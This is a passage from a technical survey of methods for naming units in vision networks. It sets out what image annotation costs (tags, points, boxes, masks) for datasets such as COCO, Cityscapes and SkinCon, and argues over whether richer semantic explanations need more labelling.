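They reduced the cost in two ways. First, they used SigLIP to choose informative photographs, mainly those where the unit was active and the concept seemed to be present, and corrected the estimate for this selection. Second, they accounted for rater errors when combining answers. Raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 photographs, raters would find about 43 of them at that error rate and wrongly mark about 6,500 others.

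With these changes, two raters and 90 photographs were enough for each pair, at a cost of $0.72. The study covered 100 units in each of two networks. The table gives the average correlations for names based on a single concept or description.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear explanations | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.123 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.067 |
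| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.077 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.094 |

Linear explanations came first in both networks, although their lead over Describe-and-Dissect in ResNet-50 is within the margin of error. They were the only one of the five methods designed to describe the full range of activations. They also use SigLIP, so the table shows the results based on human ratings without SigLIP's judgements. SigLIP still influenced which photographs the raters saw and which methods reached this stage.

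Network Dissection and MILAN were among the methods that did not pass the automatic screening. On ResNet-50, they scored 0.124 and 0.092, compared with 0.241 for linear explanations. The gaps in Broden's vocabulary probably explain much of Network Dissection's low score.

All the correlations are low. A correlation of 0.178 accounts for about 3% of the variation in a unit's activity. Rating errors lower the correlations, but one short name evidently leaves out most of what these units do.

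### Units activated by an absence

A method that only looks for what activates a unit can miss part of the unit's function, even with complete labels and a good score. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies units whose activation falls when a concept is present. Such a unit could help a network distinguish an Irish setter from a Sussex spaniel if setter features activate it and a spaniel's snout suppresses it.

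Suppose the unit applies ReLU to $a - 2b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the setter and spaniel features.

| Photograph | $a$ | $b$ | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| setter | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| setter and spaniel | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| spaniel | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A search for the concept that best matches high activations would return "setter", which is correct but incomplete. After ReLU, the unit's activation is the same for the spaniel and the car, although only the spaniel suppresses the unit.

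To find such concepts, Hesse and colleagues looked for image patches that minimize a unit's value before ReLU. They tested the patches by pasting them into a corner of the 100 photographs that activated each unit most. In the last convolutional part of VGG-19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with a suppressing patch. A ResNet-50 and a vision transformer showed the same pattern.

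In a compositional explanation such as "water AND NOT blue", NOT means that excluding blue pixels improves the match with the unit's activity in the probing images. This does not show that blue suppresses the unit. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches of concepts excluded by such formulas, activations fell no further than with random patches (2.51 compared with 2.53 in VGG-19).

A classifier can rely on the absence of a feature, and a correction that overlooks this can leave many errors in place. Hesse and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign case had a coloured patch beside it. A standard correction targeted the network's use of the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign, but the network still used the patch's absence as evidence of malignancy. When the researchers put patches on the malignant cases instead, the network recognised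 only 17% of them. Correcting for both presence and absence raised this to 43%.

The search results also depend on the choice of probing images. If the images include no spaniels, the search cannot show that spaniels suppress the setter unit. Even if it finds the suppressing patches, someone still has to recognise them as parts of a spaniel or find labelled images that match them.

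## What annotation costs and what it buys

A person needs about a second to tell whether a photograph shows a dog, but more than a minute to outline the dog. *What's the Point* (Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2015) compared types of labels on photographs from PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 kinds of object.

| Form of label | What the annotator does | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Tags | answers yes or no for each of the 20 kinds | 20.0 |
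| One point per kind | also clicks on one example of each kind present | 22.1 |
| One point per object | also clicks on every other example | 23.3 |
| Squiggles | draws a line on one example of each kind present | 34.9 |
| Masks | outlines every object | 239.7 |

Bearman and colleagues timed only the points and squiggles. For tags and masks they used rates from other studies, one second per yes-or-no answer and 79 seconds per outline. The photographs are also simple, averaging 2.8 objects each.

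The figure of 79 seconds per outline comes from *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014), where 1,000 outlines took over 22 worker hours. At that rate, the dataset's 2.5 million outlines took about 55,000 hours. Workers spent another 20,000 hours identifying which of 91 kinds of object appeared in each of the 328,000 photographs, and 10,000 hours marking every example with a cross. Eight workers per image did each of these two stages, while a single worker drew each outline. Outlining requires more skill, and only about one worker in three passed the training task.

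Outlining whole street scenes exactly takes even longer. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) report over 1.5 hours per image, including quality control. Their coarse outlines took under 7 minutes per image. These covered 67.5% of the pixels instead of 97.1%, but 97% of the pixels they covered had the same label as in the fine version. Much of the extra time therefore went into boundaries and small regions. Network Dissection enlarges a 13 × 13 map to the size of the photograph, so exact boundaries add little, and coarse outlines might work almost as well. The scoring would have to ignore unlabelled pixels instead of counting the concept as absent there.

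Zhou and colleagues give no labelling times for ADE20K, but their expert drew 29 segments per image. At 79 seconds per segment, that is 38 minutes per image, or about 16,000 hours for the whole dataset. Some doubt about the labels remained. When the expert relabelled 61 images six months later, 82.4% of the pixels got the same label.

### Attributes by the question and by the dollar

The amount of work needed to annotate attributes depends on how the questions are asked. In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues collected 312 yes-or-no attributes for each photograph by grouping them into 28 questions. One answer about belly colour, for example, settles 15 attributes. With this grouping, the whole dataset needed about 330,000 answers instead of 3.7 million.

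For *COCO Attributes*, Patterson and Hays (2016) had three workers check each of 20,112 objects for 196 attributes, such as "sleeping" or "glazed", for a total of about $7,240. Labelling all 285,000 objects in the relevant categories this way would have cost $102,600. The average object had only 9.35 of the attributes, so most of that money would have gone to recording that attributes were absent.

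They therefore used the first 20,112 objects to estimate which attributes were likely for each kind of object, and updated the estimate after each answer. Asking only about the most likely tenth of the attributes would reduce the cost for the remaining 265,000 objects to $26,712. This saves less than a factor of ten because each answer cost almost three times as much in the new task. The attributes not asked about also remain unknown, and a naming method that treats them as "no" will make the errors that missing labels cause.

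These prices also reflect low wages, so hours are a better basis for comparison than dollars. Workers earned $0.10 for a task with about 196 possible labels. At one second per label, that is $1.84 an hour, although workers who ticked only the attributes that applied may have been faster.

### A budget for 10,000 images and 100 concepts

The budget below assumes that each image shows 5 of the 100 concepts, spread over 8 separate regions, which is close to COCO's average of 7.7 objects. It also assumes that one person supplies each label and nobody checks it. The time for a box, 7 seconds, comes from *Weakly- and Semi-Supervised Panoptic Segmentation* (2018). *From colouring-in to pointillism* (Benenson and Ferrari, 2022) provides the time for sparse points. Its annotators answered questions such as "is the point on a pumpkin?" in 0.8 seconds each, and labelling 50 points took about 75 questions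 because the first answer for some points was "no".

| Level of annotation | Seconds per image | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| Tags for all 100 concepts | 100 | 278 |
| Tags, and one click per concept present | 112 | 311 |
| Tags, and a box around each region | 156 | 433 |
| Tags, and 50 labelled points | 160 | 444 |
| Tags, and an outline of each region | 732 | 2,033 |
| Every pixel, at the fine Cityscapes rate | 5,400 | 15,000 |

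The last row includes quality control and comes from a dataset with 30 classes, so it is only a rough guide.

Outlines take about 7 times as long as tags here, compared with 12 times in Bearman and colleagues' figures. The ratio is lower because tagging time grows with the vocabulary, while outlining time grows with the number of regions in the image. With 1,000 concepts, tagging would take 1,000 seconds per image, and outlining the same 8 regions would still add only 632 seconds. A larger vocabulary would probably also mean more regions to outline, but beyond several hundred concepts, tagging can take longer than outlining.

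Good task design reduces the time needed to annotate many categories. Lin and colleagues considered 91 separate questions per image prohibitively expensive, so they first asked about 11 broad groups. A worker who sees no animals can skip cats, dogs and horses. The workers' 20,000 hours come to about 27 seconds per worker per image, much less than the 91 seconds that separate questions would have taken.

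Having eight people tag every image one concept at a time, to check the tags, would increase the time from 278 hours to 2,222, more than unchecked outlines would take.

### What models have changed

Since these datasets appeared, models have taken over much of the drawing. *SAM 2* (2024) describes a model that segments objects in images and video. Annotators using it took 4.5 seconds per video frame to mark objects, compared with 37.8 seconds using an earlier model that treated each frame separately. Consecutive frames look alike, so the model may save less time on still photographs.

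If drawing the outlines in the budget did become 8.4 times faster, it would take 75 seconds per image instead of 632, and the total would fall from 2,033 hours to 487. Tagging, which means deciding what is in the picture, would then account for 57% of the work.

Its successor, *SAM 3*, introduced in late 2025, came with a labelling process that automates part of this decision too. One model proposes phrases for an image, and another draws the masks. At first, people checked whether each mask was good and whether every example of the phrase had one. Language models were then trained on their answers to do both checks. This roughly doubled the rate of labelling and let people concentrate on correcting the failures. The project produced 52 million masks with human involvement and 1.4 billion without it.

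### Three separate bills

The budgeted 2,033 hours produce a dataset that works for any number of networks. Naming units directly, as crowd workers did in 2014, takes less time at first but has to be repeated for each new layer. If three workers name each unit and each spends two minutes on it, a layer of 512 units takes 51 hours. The dataset saves time only after about 40 such layers, so labelling the units directly is the better choice for a study of one network.

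Adding a concept to the dataset means going back to every image. At the rates above, checking 10,000 photographs for "vertical rails" takes 2.8 hours. If 500 of them show rails, with 800 regions in total, outlining the regions takes another 17.6 hours. New concepts also keep turning up. Even late in the labelling of ADE20K, about one object in 300 belonged to a class the expert had not yet used.

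Other methods take much less work to add a new concept. TCAV needs only a set of example images. Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021) put the number at 50 to 150 in *What do You Mean?*, and Kim and colleagues sometimes used about 30. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* explains that with open-vocabulary segmentation, the user types a word and the program regenerates the masks only for the list that contains it. Checking 100 of the new masks for ten seconds each would take about 17 minutes, and is a sensible precaution because such models make errors.

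Moving to a new kind of image can mean annotating from scratch, sometimes with more hours per image. Cityscapes contains no heavy rain or snow because its creators believed such conditions needed specialised datasets. *MUSES* (2024), a dataset for driving under uncertainty, took 11,827 hours to annotate 2,500 images, or 4.7 hours each, about three times the Cityscapes rate. The easiest images took 3 hours and the hardest 8 hours and 40 minutes. Nearly half of the total time went to a second annotator checking for mistakes.

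A better method can reduce some of this annotation work. In *KITTI-360* (2021), another street dataset, annotators labelled a three-dimensional reconstruction of each stretch of road instead of labelling each photograph separately. Three hours of work covered about 240 frames, or 45 seconds per frame. The method works only where many pictures show the same place.

Using models to check annotations doesn't remove the need for human labels in a new domain. In *SAM 3*, the automatic check of mask quality worked on new kinds of images without further training, but the check for missed examples needed additional human labels from each domain.

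### Labels that only specialists can give

In medicine, often only a specialist can answer the questions, but the budget assumes that anyone can. In SkinCon, a dermatology dataset from 2022, dermatologists labelled 3,230 photographs of skin disease for 48 clinical concepts, such as "papule" and "ulcer". Those 155,040 yes-or-no answers would take 43 hours at one second each, but a clinical judgement is unlikely to be that quick. At an assumed eight seconds each, they would take 345 hours.

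If each photograph shows three of these findings, outlining them at 79 seconds each would add 213 hours, which is less time than the judgements take. Clicking on them would add only 6.5 hours, and a segmentation model or a non-specialist could then draw the outlines. This works if a layperson can see the edge of the finding, but where locating the edge requires clinical judgement, the specialist has to draw the outline or at least check it.

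Faster drawing therefore saves less in medicine than in street scenes, because judgement accounts for more of the cost. The need for expert judgement also makes small sets of examples more attractive. An expert had to identify the aneurysm images in Kim and colleagues' retina test, but TCAV required far fewer of them than a general dataset would.

Image-level labels like SkinCon's are enough for attribute probes, INVERT, TCAV and concept bottlenecks, but not for Network Dissection.

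### Three hundred heatmaps

Balayn and colleagues measured directly how much annotation a useful description requires. Their method, SECA, asks people to label only what seems to matter to the network:

1. A program makes a heatmap for each photograph in a sample, showing which pixels most affect the prediction.
2. People draw boxes around recognisable things in the highlighted areas and describe them in their own words, for example as a "cross" that is "blue".
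3. A program merges synonyms and builds a table that records which concepts were highlighted in which images.
4. A statistical test finds the concepts, or combinations such as "cross AND light", that go with each predicted class. Cramér's V measures the strength of each association from 0 to 1.

To study how the number of images affects the results, the researchers compared results from smaller samples of photographs with reference results from 400 other annotated photographs. The table summarises the findings. Its hours are based on the crowd workers' average of 28 minutes for ten images, with three workers annotating each image.

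| Annotated images | Worker hours | What the sample recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | concepts with an association above 0.4 |
| 200 | 28 | at least 90% of those above 0.2 |
| 300 | 42 | nearly all of those above 0.2 |

Forty-two hours is about 2% of the budget for outlines. But the reference came from the same procedure, so these figures show that the results are stable, not that they are correct. Better evidence of correctness comes from networks that the researchers deliberately biased, for instance by printing dates on photographs of women and dates with times on photographs of men. SECA found all the printed clues. The tasks had only two or three classes each, and Balayn and colleagues expect that tasks with many more classes would need more images.

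Balayn and colleagues also varied the level of detail in the labels for a network that distinguishes lobsters, great white sharks and tench, a freshwater fish. With coarse labels, the strongest concepts were "lobster", "tench" and "shark", the class names themselves. The background was a single concept, so nobody could tell whether the network relied on something reasonable, such as water around a shark. Medium labels separated "lobster claw" from "blue water" and "food". The finest labels split the background further, into items such as "plate" and "face", but finer colour terms made no difference. They consider medium detail sufficient for checking a network and the finest detail useful for correcting its training data.

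At the finest level, the crowd's concepts matched those of the trained annotators (the researchers themselves) poorly, with a precision of 0.48 and a recall of 0.61. Much of the mismatch was in wording, such as "oyster" for "shellfish". Some workers were more specific than the researchers and distinguished a shark's dorsal fin from its caudal fin.

SECA requires little annotation effort, but its heatmaps are specific to one network, so another network needs new annotations. The results describe the network's predictions but do not identify which units are responsible for them.

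### What the labels buy

A description can be richer by including a name, drawing on a broader vocabulary, giving a location, combining concepts, or showing an effect on the network's output. The table compares the main methods on these five points. "Labels" means the labels needed for a new study, beyond those used to train the network.

| Method | Labels | Names | Location | Combination of concepts | Effect on output |
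|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | masks | 1,197 concepts | yes | no | no |
| Net2Vec | masks, or tags | 682 with masks, 1,189 with tags | with masks | no | no |
| Compositional Explanations | masks | 1,105 concepts | yes | yes | no |
| Open-vocabulary formulas | a list of words | any the segmenter knows | yes | yes | no |
| Attribute nodes (2015) | tags | 25 attributes | no | no | yes, by removing nodes |
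| INVERT | tags or class labels | 1,473 in its ImageNet test | no | yes | no |
| TCAV | example images | any the user can illustrate | no | no | yes, by sensitivity |
| CLIP-Dissect | a list of words | 20,000 by default | no | no | no |
| SECA | boxes and words on heatmaps | free choice | yes | yes | association only |
| Class selectivity index | none | training classes | no | no | no |
| ACE | none | none | yes | no | yes, by sensitivity |
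| Critical Subnetworks | none | none | no | no | yes, by switching off filters |

Masks buy location and little else, since INVERT can combine concepts without them.

The last column is almost independent of the labels. Critical Subnetworks, as Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas describe it, learns a gate for every filter and closes as many as it can while the network still recognises a given class. This identifies the filters that matter for that class without naming the concepts they detect. Network Dissection names units without showing whether they matter, so a unit can overlap perfectly with lamps even if later layers don't use its output.

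Labels alone cannot show whether a concept affects what a network does, because they only record what is in the images. Balayn and colleagues ran into this problem with one of their biased networks, which had learned to use printed dates and city names. Their test also flagged "coat", which was highlighted in 13% of the photographs of women and 2% of those of men. The coats were always next to the printed text, so the highlighting may have been just noise in the heatmaps. Finding out requires an intervention, such as removing the coats or the units that respond to them.

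Interventions mostly require computing time. Running 10,000 photographs through the network with each of 512 units switched off in turn takes 5.12 million passes. Comparing the new predictions with the old ones requires no labels.

### The argument for a trade-off

The survey's count found that semantic feedback and annotation dependence tend to go together. The case that they *must* do so can be put in four steps:

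1. The names of concepts come from outside the network.
2. A name attaches to something in the network through examples that people have marked.
3. Finer marking costs more.
4. Therefore richer semantic feedback costs more annotation.

**Names come from outside the network.** The names of a classifier's output units, such as "zebra" or "kitchen", come from the people who labelled the training images. The network would make the same predictions if its outputs had only numbers. The class selectivity index uses these class names to name hidden units, which takes little extra annotation when the training labels happen to include the right names.

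**Names attach through marked examples.** This step holds only if "marked" includes captions that people wrote for other reasons. Colour is the best counterexample to a stricter reading, because a program labels it automatically. CLIP-Dissect also names units without any images that people marked for the purpose. In both cases, people still supplied the link between words and images. The weaker claim doesn't imply that a new study has to pay for any marking.

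Finer marking costs more, and Benenson and Ferrari offer the strongest objection to using it. IoU counts pixels and ignores how they are arranged, so a sample of labelled points can estimate it, much as a poll estimates a vote. They ranked 15 segmentation methods by IoU using 25,000 points, and the ranking was almost identical to the one from 153 million pixels, with a correlation of 0.97.

The same approach could work for naming units. Sampling 50 points in each of 10,000 images gives 500,000 points. A unit that fires on 0.5% of them covers 2,500, and a concept that fills 0.2% of the pixels covers 1,000. If 300 points are in both groups, the estimated IoU is 300/3,200, or 0.094, with a standard error of about 0.005 if the points are independent. Points in the same image are not fully independent, so the real error would be larger, but probably still small enough to distinguish this unit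 from one at the 0.04 cut-off.

Points still take longer than tags in the budget, at 444 hours compared with 278, but marking location need not take seven times as long as tagging. Points are also unreliable for small concepts, because one that fills 0.02% of the pixels would cover only 100 of the 500,000 points. Where labels overlap, as with a button on a shirt on a person, annotators must answer several questions for each point.

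Even if the first three steps are correct, it doesn't follow that richer feedback always costs more, because only some kinds require extra annotation. Feedback about location requires finer annotation, and a broader vocabulary requires more annotation of some kind. Feedback about combinations of existing labels or effects on the model's output requires neither.

Existing labels limit what a combination can express, as with the vertical rails, and an intervention on an unnamed unit shows only that something matters. A defender of the trade-off could cite both points, but they show only that new distinctions need new labels from somewhere. Whether the researcher has to pay for those labels depends on whether someone has already drawn the distinction in another dataset or in the text that trained a model. Someone probably has for lamps and rails, but for a rare finding on a retina, the researcher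 may have to find a specialist and pay for their time.
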